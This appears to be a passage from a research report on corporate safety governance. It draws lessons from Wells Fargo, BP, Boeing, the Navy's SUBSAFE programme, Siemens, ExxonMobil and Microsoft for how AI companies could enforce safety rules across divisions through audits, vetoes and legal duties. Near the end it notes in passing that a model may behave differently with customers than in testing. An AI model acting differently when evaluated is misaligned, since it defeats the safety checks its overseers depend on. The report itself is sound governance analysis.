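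Hidden information explains the board's slow response better than it explains the executives'. It doesn't fully excuse the board, whose audit committee received accurate figures in May 2016 showing more than 2,000 dismissals in the previous two years. Stumpf misread a revealing figure in 2013. He and other leaders overlooked the employees the bank hadn't caught, and didn't ask why so many people kept breaking the same rule. NASA's engineers had similarly come to accept damaged O-rings.

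The bank's definition of harm made this mistake easier. Until well into 2015, its central staff believed that the false accounts hadn't harmed customers, because they counted only financial losses such as fees. About 95% of the accounts later counted as potentially unauthorized incurred no fees, so under that definition a bank could misuse the personal details of millions of people and record almost no harm.

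The evidence is strong that Loughlin lacked authority, but even with a veto he might have let the sales goals stand. During 2014 he came to believe that the Community Bank was improving, and he had some reason to, since allegations of misconduct had fallen after the end of 2013. In February 2015 he recommended no pay cuts for its leaders, which he considered a close call, and the bank lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium.

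Incentives clearly mattered, but pressure from managers seems to have mattered more than bonuses. The law firm reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had resigned or lost their jobs over sales misconduct. Many blamed sales pressure, and few mentioned bonuses. They may have preferred to seem frightened rather than greedy, but the directors thought other evidence supported their account. Fear of dismissal or public criticism seems to have distorted behaviour much as bonuses do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

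Measuring quality as well as sales didn't solve the problem. At one point the bank required a $100 deposit before a new account earned sales credit, and some employees met the requirement by moving the money themselves. One branch manager had staff falsify customers' phone numbers so that the bank couldn't survey people who might complain. An AI company could have a similar problem if it rewards a team for a good score on a safety test that the team runs itself.

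The share of new Wells Fargo accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It then rose to more than 95% by 2016, as the bank slowed the growth of its sales goals and paid more attention to misconduct. This pattern supports the incentive explanation, though we can't tell from it how much of the rise came from the change in goals and how much from closer scrutiny.

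Leaders' choices also played a part, since regional managers had told Tolstedt and her deputies that the goals were too high. According to one witness, Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending an aggressive January sales campaign would hurt the whole year's figures. On her lawyers' advice, she declined to be interviewed.

Blaming Tolstedt was also convenient for the directors. According to a California State Assembly briefing, the four directors who led the inquiry included the board's chair, its vice chair and the head of its risk committee. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called such inquiries only "nominally" independent. The directors did admit that they should have centralized risk staff sooner and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

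### The asset cap and the bank's repair

Wells Fargo ended its branch sales goals and began to pay staff for customer service instead. It cancelled or reclaimed more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay. In 2016 it moved 4,100 risk employees from the divisions to the central risk organization and planned to move another 1,100 the next year. The Community Bank's risk officer now reported to the chief risk officer instead of to the head of the division.

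The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, didn't think this was enough. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), it explained that Wells Fargo had lacked an effective way to manage all its main risks across the firm. It also told the bank's board in writing that the directors had fallen short of its expectations, and the bank agreed to replace four of them. The Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its governance. The limit was $1.95 trillion in assets, and Wells Fargo expected it to reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*).

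Unlike a one-time fine, the cap cost the bank money for as long as the problem lasted. It also limited the whole bank, including divisions that had opened no false accounts. Managers in those divisions therefore had a reason to want the problem fixed, and headquarters had a reason to insist on it.

The cap lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025, after outside firms and Fed staff had reviewed the bank's changes (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Fed ended the rest of its enforcement action in March 2026, noting that the work had taken nearly a decade (Federal Reserve, 2026). That September, the bank chose Scott Powell as its next chief risk officer. *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase* (Wack, 2026) reports that the chief executive had originally hired Powell to help fix the bank's regulatory problems.

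Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the repair to focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Barr had overseen the Federal Reserve's bank supervision for part of that time, so he had some interest in concluding that it had worked. It is also hard to credit the growth cap with the whole repair, because Wells Fargo had ended its sales goals, and customers were putting money into more than 95% of new accounts, before the cap existed. The cap probably did more for risk management across the firm than for the original problem in the branches.

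House Financial Services Committee Democrats were less satisfied, and in a June 2025 letter to the Federal Reserve they listed later penalties against Wells Fargo, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in the interests of investment clients. A bank can meet a regulator's conditions for managing risk and still mistreat customers in another division.

### What BP measured at its refineries

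On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, blamed organizational and safety deficiencies at every level of the company. On the board's recommendation, BP formed and paid for a panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, to study all five of its American refineries.

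The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can cause a fire or explosion. BP had company-wide standards for process safety, but the panel found that its management system didn't ensure that the refineries met them on time. Problem areas included equipment inspections, critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices.

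Each refinery had its own safety culture. The panel found an open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point in Washington state, but not at Toledo in Ohio. In its workforce survey after the explosion, 12% of full-time health, safety and environmental staff at Cherry Point said process safety programmes didn't have enough money, compared with 49% at Texas City and 63% at Toledo. The Toledo figure comes from fewer than 25 people, but the differences suggest that the same headquarters had quite different effects at different refineries.

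BP judged process safety mainly by injury rates. A refinery can prevent falls while its pipes corrode, so the improvement in these rates gave managers false confidence. BP also collected some more relevant figures, but it combined them as they moved up the organization, and the figures that formally reached the division in charge of refining no longer showed how each refinery was doing. If four refineries each had 2% of their inspections overdue and a fifth had 42%, the average would be 10%, and nobody could tell from it which refinery was dangerous.

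Hidden information therefore explains the failure at BP better than it explains the failure of Wells Fargo's executives. But the panel concluded only that BP's top executives either hadn't received warnings about particular refineries or hadn't responded to them effectively. If they did receive the warnings, leadership was partly at fault, and better reports wouldn't have been enough.

Incentives probably made things worse. BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with the oil company Amoco in 1998. Maintenance spending there fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. After the merger, BP challenged each refinery to cut its budget by a further 25% without endangering the plant. At least one senior manager told the panel that progress toward the cut became a milestone in each plant manager's performance contract. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because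 BP could measure the savings exactly, while damage to the plant might take years to appear.

The panel found too little evidence to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety. The head of refining said he was not aware of the company ever refusing money for a known safety problem. Plant managers may have stopped asking because they thought their superiors wanted low budgets, but this was hard to check because most of those managers had since moved on and few old budget records survived.

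Headquarters had also given the refineries too many rules. It introduced one programme after another, on matters from process safety to driving, usually without extra money or advice about which mattered most. Senior refinery managers called them "unfunded mandates", and workers found it hard to take each new one seriously. The panel thought this overload might have weakened process safety. An AI company could make the same mistake by adding another questionnaire to its launch review after every incident.

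### BP's safety function after Deepwater Horizon

BP made many changes after Texas City, including appointing a new safety chief. But the Baker panel had examined only BP's American refineries, and the next disaster came from the exploration and production division. In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, causing an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig and a huge oil spill.

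According to the Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball*, BP's own investigation recommended clearer standards for safety-critical work and better ways to ensure that staff fixed faults found in audits. Three years earlier, the Baker panel had criticized BP for failing to fix such faults at its refineries. The article also criticized the national commission on the spill for not asking why BP's attempt to build a safety culture had failed. Without that inquiry, it is hard to tell whether the drilling division ignored the lessons of Texas City or never received them in a useful form.

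In September 2010 BP announced a central Safety & Operational Risk function with much stronger powers. According to Reliable Plant's *BP CEO sets up new safety and risk unit*, it could intervene in any of BP's technical activities, and would place its own experts in operating units, make sure the units followed common standards, and audit them. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to the chief executive. A BP spokesman said Bly would have more power than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in each business could intervene if they thought its practices unsafe (Claims Journal (2010)). BP also began to review its incentives.

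On paper, BP's experts could now see conditions at a refinery or rig for themselves, without waiting for a combined figure to reach London, and could act on what they saw. BP's design was also stricter than Wells Fargo's before the scandal, when the division's risk officer answered to Tolstedt.

It is much harder to tell whether the new function worked. The announcement describes its powers but not how its staff used them. Several years without a major accident would be weak evidence, because major accidents are rare. The Baker panel also warned that a quiet period can encourage complacency. A record of how often the experts stopped work against a manager's wishes, and whether doing so hurt their careers, would be much stronger evidence.

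### What Boeing's employees understood

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress required an expert review of Boeing's safety management. The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, convened a panel in March 2023. The panel drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews, and published its findings in the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* in February 2024. Congress hadn't asked the panel to explain the crashes, so the findings mostly concern the safety system Boeing built afterwards.

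Boeing stated in its 2022 policy that "we make safety our top priority". The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Many employees knew little about Boeing's safety programme, its purpose or their part in it. The written procedures matched international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing. When Boeing revised its main safety manual, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite". The company tracked how many people completed the training but not whether they had learned anything. Many employees doubted that the programme would last.

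This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, but it doesn't show that Boeing's leaders were insincere. The panel praised a program in which trained employees taught colleagues about safety, and found that the company's courses had become more practical each year. A large organization can also need several years to explain a complicated new system to its staff.

At Boeing, employees' warnings could get lost before they reached senior executives. Many employees doubted that Speak Up, the company's reporting system, would keep them anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers about problems. The panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Managers could also be investigating reports from within their own reporting line, so some employees hesitated to report problems for fear of retaliation. Senior executives might therefore have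 received few reports and concluded that there were few problems.

### Boeing staff who work for the regulator

The FAA delegates some of its work to more than 1,000 Boeing employees, who inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests. They know far more about a new aircraft than a visiting inspector could, but they depend on Boeing for their pay and careers.

In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of this work from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave these employees a neutral adviser to help with complaints. The panel concluded that the reorganization had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salary and furlough decisions. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, so the change existed only "on paper". A supervisor who influenced an engineer's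 pay could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

Pressure could also come from outside Boeing. FAA employees described cases in which FAA managers, without consulting the responsible staff, made agreements with Boeing that overruled them. Giving decisions to an outside regulator protects a safety rule only if the regulator's managers support the people who enforce it.

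Boeing's executives had a fairly weak financial reason to put safety first. In 2022, product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual incentive award, or roughly $43,000 of a $1 million award. Their longer-term awards also required them to complete safety training, but attending a course costs much less than delaying an aircraft. Boeing may have changed the formula since then.

The evidence from Boeing points most strongly to a mix of incentives and a lack of independence, which probably led to information being hidden. The evidence for leadership choice as a cause is weaker, because the panel didn't investigate who approved particular aircraft or overruled particular warnings. Interviews also can't establish how often managers interfered. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its efforts to protect certification staff were working, but the company supplied none.

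According to FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and by September 2024 was tracking the completion of each one. But Boeing could complete a recommendation by issuing another procedure that employees don't understand. A stronger test than tracking completion would be to repeat the interviews to see whether certification staff felt safer refusing a manager.

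### The bias of learning from disasters

Wells Fargo, BP and Boeing are well documented because something went badly wrong at each, which makes it easy to blame whatever they had in common. Suppose 80 of 100 large companies let divisions run their own risk staff, and 5% of companies have a disaster under either structure. Four of the five disasters will happen at companies with divisional risk staff. Someone who read only the five inquiries might blame that structure, even though it made no difference in this example.

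We can learn a little more from comparisons within a company than from the mere fact that a decentralized company had a scandal. BP's Cherry Point refinery had a better safety culture than its Toledo refinery under the same headquarters, which suggests that local managers matter too. At Wells Fargo, misconduct fell after the bank eased its sales goals.

Investigators also work backwards from a known result. Wells Fargo's lawyers knew which warnings to search for among 35 million documents, while Loughlin had to judge them as they arrived, mixed with reports of real progress. The investigators' instructions also affected what they found. BP told the Baker panel in its charter not to assign blame, and the Boeing panel wasn't asked to investigate accidents, so both were likely to attribute failures to systems and culture. Wells Fargo's directors had to decide whose pay to take back and had their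 own reputations to protect, so they had more reason to name individuals. These instructions may partly explain why the role of leaders' choices appears to differ between the three companies.

Harm from AI may be harder to count than the harm at BP or Wells Fargo. The explosion at Texas City was obvious, and false accounts left records in Wells Fargo's own computers, though the bank took until August 2017 to reach its figure of 3.5 million. If a chatbot gives someone a small but important piece of help with a weapon, or makes a lonely teenager more isolated, its maker may never find out. AI companies will then have to rely on indirect measures, as BP relied on injury rates. A company might report fewer offensive answers every month and still not know whether its model would help a skilled attacker.

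AI developers have one advantage over BP, which couldn't deliberately cause a refinery explosion to test its safety measures. They can give a model a dangerous request thousands of times before release and study its answers.

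## Which governance structures have made one rule hold across divisions?

A single safety rule has held best across divisions when people outside a division could stop its work and the division had to prove it had followed the rule. The US Navy's submarine safety programme works this way and has the strongest record. Siemens, ExxonMobil and Microsoft have tried other structures, but their results are harder to judge because the companies themselves report most of them. Internal audit of AI safety, which some researchers recommend, is still mostly a proposal.

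### A veto outside the programme: the US Navy

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. About 14% of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 might have been.

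Within two months the Navy had created a programme called SUBSAFE. In its present form, SUBSAFE divides power over each submarine among three groups:

- Programme managers answer for the submarine's cost, schedule and performance.
- A technical authority, made up of specialist engineers, sets the standards and decides whether to allow an exception.
- A safety office audits the work and checks that everyone has followed the requirements.

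Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, the programme manager must present the evidence for a new or overhauled submarine's safety to a senior official before sea trials can begin. The technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill studied SUBSAFE as a possible model for the oil industry. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* adds that managers can choose only from designs the technical authority has already accepted, so they can't trade safety for speed.

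Workers on Navy submarines sign records of each weld, test and repair, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy won't certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. A manager can't get around this rule by vouching for the team's competence. Meyer and Rowan thought that this kind of assurance let organizations keep policies they didn't follow.

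The same requirements apply to later changes. Anyone who opens up a certified system must record what they did, test it and sign for it before the submarine counts as certified again. AI companies mostly lack an equivalent rule. Under one, a team that connected an approved model to laboratory robots would lose the approval until it had tested the combination, and nobody would first have to decide whether the change was "material".

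SUBSAFE is also narrow. It covers only keeping water out of the submarine and bringing it back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. BP's refinery managers, by contrast, had so many safety initiatives that they couldn't tell which mattered most.

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 50 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and had not been certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

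The drop is much too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it, because submarines and their crews' training also changed over those decades. According to Sullivan, the evidence indicates that SUBSAFE wouldn't have prevented the loss of Scorpion, so the programme doesn't cover everything that can sink a submarine.

The programme also weakened for a time. In the mid-1980s, after audits and a series of equipment failures, a review found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat requirements as goals. Partly in response to this complacency, the Navy made the safety office an independent organization in September 1985, 22 years after the loss of Thresher. It had gone the previous two decades without losing a certified submarine, even though the full structure was not yet in place.

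SUBSAFE clearly needs many skilled people, though Sullivan didn't say how much it costs. From 1998, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships hired more than 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of only 300. Sullivan still worried that staff cuts would leave too few experts to check the work.

Unlike a multidivisional company, the submarine force has what Sullivan called "a single mission or product line", and it doesn't lose customers to a rival when a submarine is late. Many of the designers and senior managers also go aboard during sea trials, so they share the danger if they have approved bad work. An AI executive who approves a launch rarely bears that much of the harm.

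But private shipyards, which do have profits to protect, also build and repair submarines. The Navy writes SUBSAFE into their contracts, stations officials to monitor them, and audits their work. The shipyards follow the rule because the Navy can refuse the submarine. An AI company could copy this internally by letting the people who control a model withhold it from any product team that hasn't produced the required evidence.

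### Central compliance staff: Siemens

Companies can also have central staff enforce a rule across divisions without depending on division heads for their pay and careers. Wells Fargo and BP moved toward this structure after their scandals. Siemens, the German engineering group, had to build a much larger compliance organization after investigators found that it had bribed public officials.

On December 15, 2008, Siemens settled with German and American authorities for about €1 billion in fines and penalties (Siemens, 2008). The American criminal penalty was $450 million. According to Foley & Lardner's *Siemens Settles Largest Ever FCPA Enforcement Action* (2008), three subsidiaries also pleaded guilty, but each paid $500,000, and the parent company paid the other $448.5 million. Headquarters therefore had a strong reason to control what its subsidiaries did.

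Siemens also had to accept an outside monitor for four years, and engaged Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister. He had to make sure that the group set up effective governance and obeyed the law. Waigel could look inside the company, which outsiders usually can't do, and had no career there to protect.

PwC's *FCPA services practice alert* describes on-site teams that installed and tested controls at more than 60 Siemens entities in 35 countries over nine months, with support for over 100 more. PwC was one of the consultancies Siemens paid to do this, so its account is good evidence of how much work was done, but not of whether the controls were effective.

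Siemens (2012) lists the centralization of bank accounts among its reforms. This was one of the simplest changes and may have been among the most useful. A policy against bribery depends on employees' cooperation, but a local manager who ignores it will find it harder to pay a bribe without control of a bank account.

Siemens's new controls had gaps, however. In 2008 the company exempted import and export companies involved in sales and bidding from one of its approval checks. 100Reporters (2021), a nonprofit news organization, reports that Siemens used intermediaries in China without proper checks, even though it classed them as "high-risk". In October 2009 an employee named Liu warned the head of Siemens's Chinese healthcare business by email that the company was bypassing the anti-corruption assessment in some deals. A later internal review found that Siemens was reconsidering the exemption.

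This resembles Google's treatment of "experimental" releases, where the rule stayed in place but a category of work fell outside it. Central staff can't enforce a rule against business that the rule exempts, so the power to grant exemptions needs as much protection as the power to inspect. In the Navy, the technical authority holds the power to grant exemptions.

The problem with intermediaries continued. IMPO's *Slammed for Bribery, Siemens Ignored Red Flags* reports that in October 2011 Waigel warned Siemens that resellers might have relationships with government officials. It also mentions later investigations in Brazil and China. An investigation doesn't prove that the reforms failed. A group with hundreds of thousands of employees will have some misconduct under any system, and better controls may uncover more of it.

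The figures are ambiguous in the same way. 100Reporters' *Siemens Confidential* (2015) found that reports of wrongdoing had risen while penalties had fallen. Reports may have risen because employees trusted the new channels, and penalties may have fallen because the cases were less serious or because managers had become more lenient. Siemens declined to discuss particular cases, citing privacy laws.

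Waigel's reports could have helped settle this, but 100Reporters had to sue the US Justice Department to get them. The department, Siemens and Waigel all resisted, and the versions a court eventually ordered released were heavily redacted, according to Canadian Manufacturing. Siemens's anti-bribery commitment had wide reach and real enforcement, but the public could hardly check it. An outside monitor at an AI company would have the same weakness if nobody published the findings.

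### One management system for every site: ExxonMobil

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and agreed to pay $900 million to settle civil claims by the federal government and Alaska. In 1992 Exxon introduced the Operations Integrity Management System, a single set of requirements for the whole company.

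The system has 11 elements, including managers' responsibilities, equipment design and maintenance, handling changes, emergency preparation and accident investigation. Rex Tillerson, then the chief executive, told the Oil Spill Commission that it guided more than 80,000 employees as well as contractors around the world. A refinery manager and a tanker captain face different dangers and can use local knowledge to deal with them, but both have to show how they have dealt with each element.

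The commission called the reported improvements "impressive". ExxonMobil had reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009 and its lowest-ever rate of injuries that kept people off work. A firm that rates corporate governance had also given it ten out of ten.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the company supplied them and the injury rate is the same kind of figure that led BP to false confidence before the Texas City explosion. A high rating from outsiders can also mislead. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, reviewers surveyed its crew and found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". In the same survey, 46% of the crew felt that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

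Tillerson rejected the commission's conclusion that the whole industry had a safety problem, objecting that "the commission did not investigate the entire industry" (Claims Journal, *Exxon CEO Disputes Finding on BP that Industry Is Lax on Safety*, 2011). His objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the commission's praise of ExxonMobil. The commission hadn't inspected ExxonMobil's sites as closely as it had investigated BP's well, so the praise rests largely on what the company told it.

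There is some evidence that company-wide systems don't produce the same conduct everywhere. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. These figures cover the whole industry, not just ExxonMobil, but they suggest that a global manual affects conduct less than local rules and culture do.

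A single system mostly burdens the people who have to use it. Crews at Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, complained that their safety manual was "hard to navigate" and didn't clearly separate what they had to do from how to do it. An AI company that wrote one manual for chatbots, cloud services and office software could easily have the same trouble. ExxonMobil's approach is the easiest of these structures to copy on paper, so it is probably also the easiest to adopt without changing daily work.

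### Deputies in every division: Microsoft's security reforms

Microsoft's security reforms are the closest case because they concern an AI developer's own divisions. In 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558 broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated the attack, concluded in 2024 that the company's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul", as quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

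Microsoft responded by expanding the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. It appointed deputy chief information security officers for its main security functions and every engineering division. The deputies report directly to the chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. They also form a council responsible for cyber risk across the company. Their areas include AI, cloud services and gaming, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) announced three more deputies, for European regulation, internal operations, and partners and suppliers.

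A deputy who covers the cloud division can learn about its products and attend its meetings without reporting to its executives, who may dislike the deputy's advice. At Wells Fargo, the equivalent adviser reported to the head of the Community Bank. Microsoft's 2023 description of the responsible AI leads in its product groups was less clear about whom they reported to.

Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, so they can no longer treat it purely as a cost to their division. Computer Weekly reported that every employee would have to meet security requirements in performance reviews. Senior leaders began to review progress every week. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, Microsoft tried to measure a neglected duty and pay for it, instead of removing bonuses for other work.

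But paying people for progress on a list of objectives gives them a reason to complete the list, whether or not that makes the company safer. When Wells Fargo required a deposit in each new account, employees moved the money themselves. A security target is less vulnerable to this problem if a computer can verify it. By April 2025, for example, Microsoft was using one standard set of software to check about 90% of the digital tokens that prove a user's identity, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). This percentage is a good measure of whether teams have adopted the rule, but not of how many break-ins the rule prevents.

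Microsoft told THE Journal that the effort equalled the work of 34,000 engineers for 11 months. That is about 15% of Microsoft's 223,000 employees, and few AI safety programmes can have received anything close to that much labour.

Progress has still been slow. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* says the previous report, from November 2025, had 28 objectives. If the list hasn't changed, ten objectives were in none of these groups, and Microsoft had fully met only about one in nine, more than two years after the board's criticism. Microsoft sets and grades the objectives itself, but the modest figures suggest that it isn't simply declaring success.

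Microsoft builds many of the new controls into the shared systems that its teams use to write and run software, so the controls apply by default and a product team would have to make an effort to avoid them. Siemens did something similar with bank accounts. An AI group could set its launch software to block any division's release that lacks a completed safety test.

Security lapses are more likely to have consequences than AI safety lapses, though. Attackers look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, so a careless division may soon suffer a break-in, and customers who care about security can take their business elsewhere. A division that skips testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may never face any consequence. The reforms show that Microsoft can place independent staff across its divisions and change executives' pay when it wants to, but not whether it would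 do so for a risk that its customers can't see and no government board has condemned.

### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed that AI companies adopt a structure common in banking. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, divides the work on risk between three groups:

| Line | Who belongs to it at an AI company | What they do |
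|---|---|---|
| The business | Researchers, product teams and their managers | Build the product and manage its risks |
| The risk function | Risk, legal and compliance staff | Advise product teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Check whether the other two groups' work can be trusted |

Internal audit here means a permanent team, independent of senior management, that reports to the board of directors. Most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. If the chief risk officer tells them that the company tests every product, the head of audit can tell them whether to believe it. Wells Fargo's directors would have benefited from such a check on the dismissal figures they received in 2015.

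*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) suggests audit tasks such as attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents to find out whether a company follows its safety framework. Auditors could also ask why a company doesn't test for a particular danger, and receive complaints from employees who fear their managers.

An auditor can check a sample of launches instead of examining every product. Suppose a group makes hundreds of launches a year and skips a required test on 10% of them. An auditor who picks 30 launches at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one that skipped the test (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% of launches skip the test, the chance falls to about 45%, so the auditor would need a larger sample. The auditor also needs a complete list of launches. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India might not have appeared on such a list if the company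 didn't count it as a launch.

In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% reported that their organization used the three lines model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. A survey of 37 German multinationals found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the sample is small, and managers may feel safer after an audit without being safer.

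Critics object that several layers of control let each group rely on the others, as Peter, the product manager, trusted that another team had approved a tool. Risk staff may also see only what the business chooses to show them. Schuett accepts these problems but thinks they depend mostly on how a company sets up the model. That may be right, but it makes the model hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation.

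Internal audit would slow AI companies down somewhat. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett estimates that auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in it. Few people know both auditing and AI. Managers can also informally win over auditors who are independent on the organizational chart.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider what internal auditors should examine. Testing models directly gives the best information about dangerous abilities, but it is expensive and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing who makes decisions, and who can override them, is cheaper and barely delays a launch, and these arrangements change less often than models do. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once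 a year would miss the run-up to about two in three releases.

For a large group, auditing decisions seems a better place to start than testing models. Outside organizations already test some models, but there is little sign that anyone independent checks whether the divisions follow the rules. Auditors could have established who approved Bard, and on what evidence, without being experts on chatbots.

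### Which AI groups have these structures?

In 2022 Schuett found that large technology groups all seemed to have an internal audit team, but that these teams often neglected the harm AI might do to society. Schuett therefore thought these groups needed to "bring AI to internal audit", while smaller labs needed to set up an audit team.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) suggests that most companies don't involve internal audit in governing AI or have a central risk function. It scored five companies on both. For internal audit, one company received 25% and the other four received zero. For a central risk function, all five received zero. The scores depend on what companies publish, so a zero doesn't prove that a company has no auditors.

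Microsoft's public account is now the clearest among the large groups because its Frontier Governance Framework gives internal audit an explicit role. Meta's framework uses the phrase "lines of defense", but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still recommended that Meta set up a way to audit the framework. Meta may therefore lack an audit process, or it may have one that it hasn't published.

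The institute also recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. Amazon's Responsible AI programme sounds more like a risk function than an audit team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI promises to review compliance regularly and let employees report breaches anonymously, but doesn't mention an internal audit function. Alibaba has safety staff in both its Qwen model team and its group security team, according to the institute, but it hasn't published a framework for auditors to check.

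### Inside the lab or outside it?

Each of these structures has to place the people who check compliance either inside or outside the model lab. Google's moves of its safety staff showed that those inside see more of what the developers are doing but depend more on the people they judge.

Staff who enforce a rule can work inside a division without the division controlling their careers. The Navy's safety office is part of the directorate responsible for submarines, but it can stop a certification on its own authority. Microsoft's deputy security chiefs cover particular divisions and report to the security chief. Meta's FTC-mandated privacy officers work inside the company, but only a committee of independent directors can remove them.

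The American nuclear industry also uses inspectors who understand the work but don't answer to the plant's managers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The Oil Spill Commission describes inspection teams of about 20 people, roughly a third of them permanent staff and the rest on loan from the industry. People lent for a single inspection can't come from the company being inspected.

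The institute grades each plant from one to five and reads out the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. An industry insurer charges poorly graded plants more. In 1988, after inspectors had reported workers asleep on the job at the Peach Bottom plant, several senior executives lost their jobs, partly because of the institute's criticism. The institute's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million for each of the 66 sites it inspected.

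AI companies would find this harder to copy because they compete more directly. An inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn a lot from an unreleased Google model. Gomez and colleagues suggest more limited arrangements, such as giving different auditors different levels of access, or letting them examine sensitive material only in a secure room. They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The head of audit would know where to look, and the specialists would have less to lose by reporting what they found.

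On the available evidence, an AI group should probably keep its safety testers close to the developers but have someone outside the lab set the testers' pay and decide whether they keep their jobs. The testers would also need the right to see unreleased models and to stop a launch until the safety evidence was complete. The Navy's record supports most of this, but no AI developer has tried the full combination long enough to show whether it works. Evidence about a model is also less reliable than evidence about a weld, because a model may behave differently with customers than it does in a test. Even complete evidence could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

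All of these arrangements need someone at the top willing to back the checkers. Internal auditors report to the board, which works reasonably well if the board can dismiss the chief executive. At SpaceX, auditors who found that a launch had broken the rules would report it to a board that Musk chairs and controls.

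## Can law hold a whole corporate group to its AI safety promises?

Law can reach a whole corporate group, but the new AI safety laws mostly bind whichever company trained a model. A business that builds a product on another company's model usually has no duties under these laws. The fines in the American laws are tiny for a large group. The first serious enforcement has been against OpenAI, a lab with a single business.

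### Which company has to obey?

Courts enforce duties against legal persons, such as corporations, and a division usually isn't one. Search and Cloud are divisions of Google LLC, so an order against Google LLC would cover both. It wouldn't automatically cover Waymo, a self-driving car company that is a separate Alphabet subsidiary.

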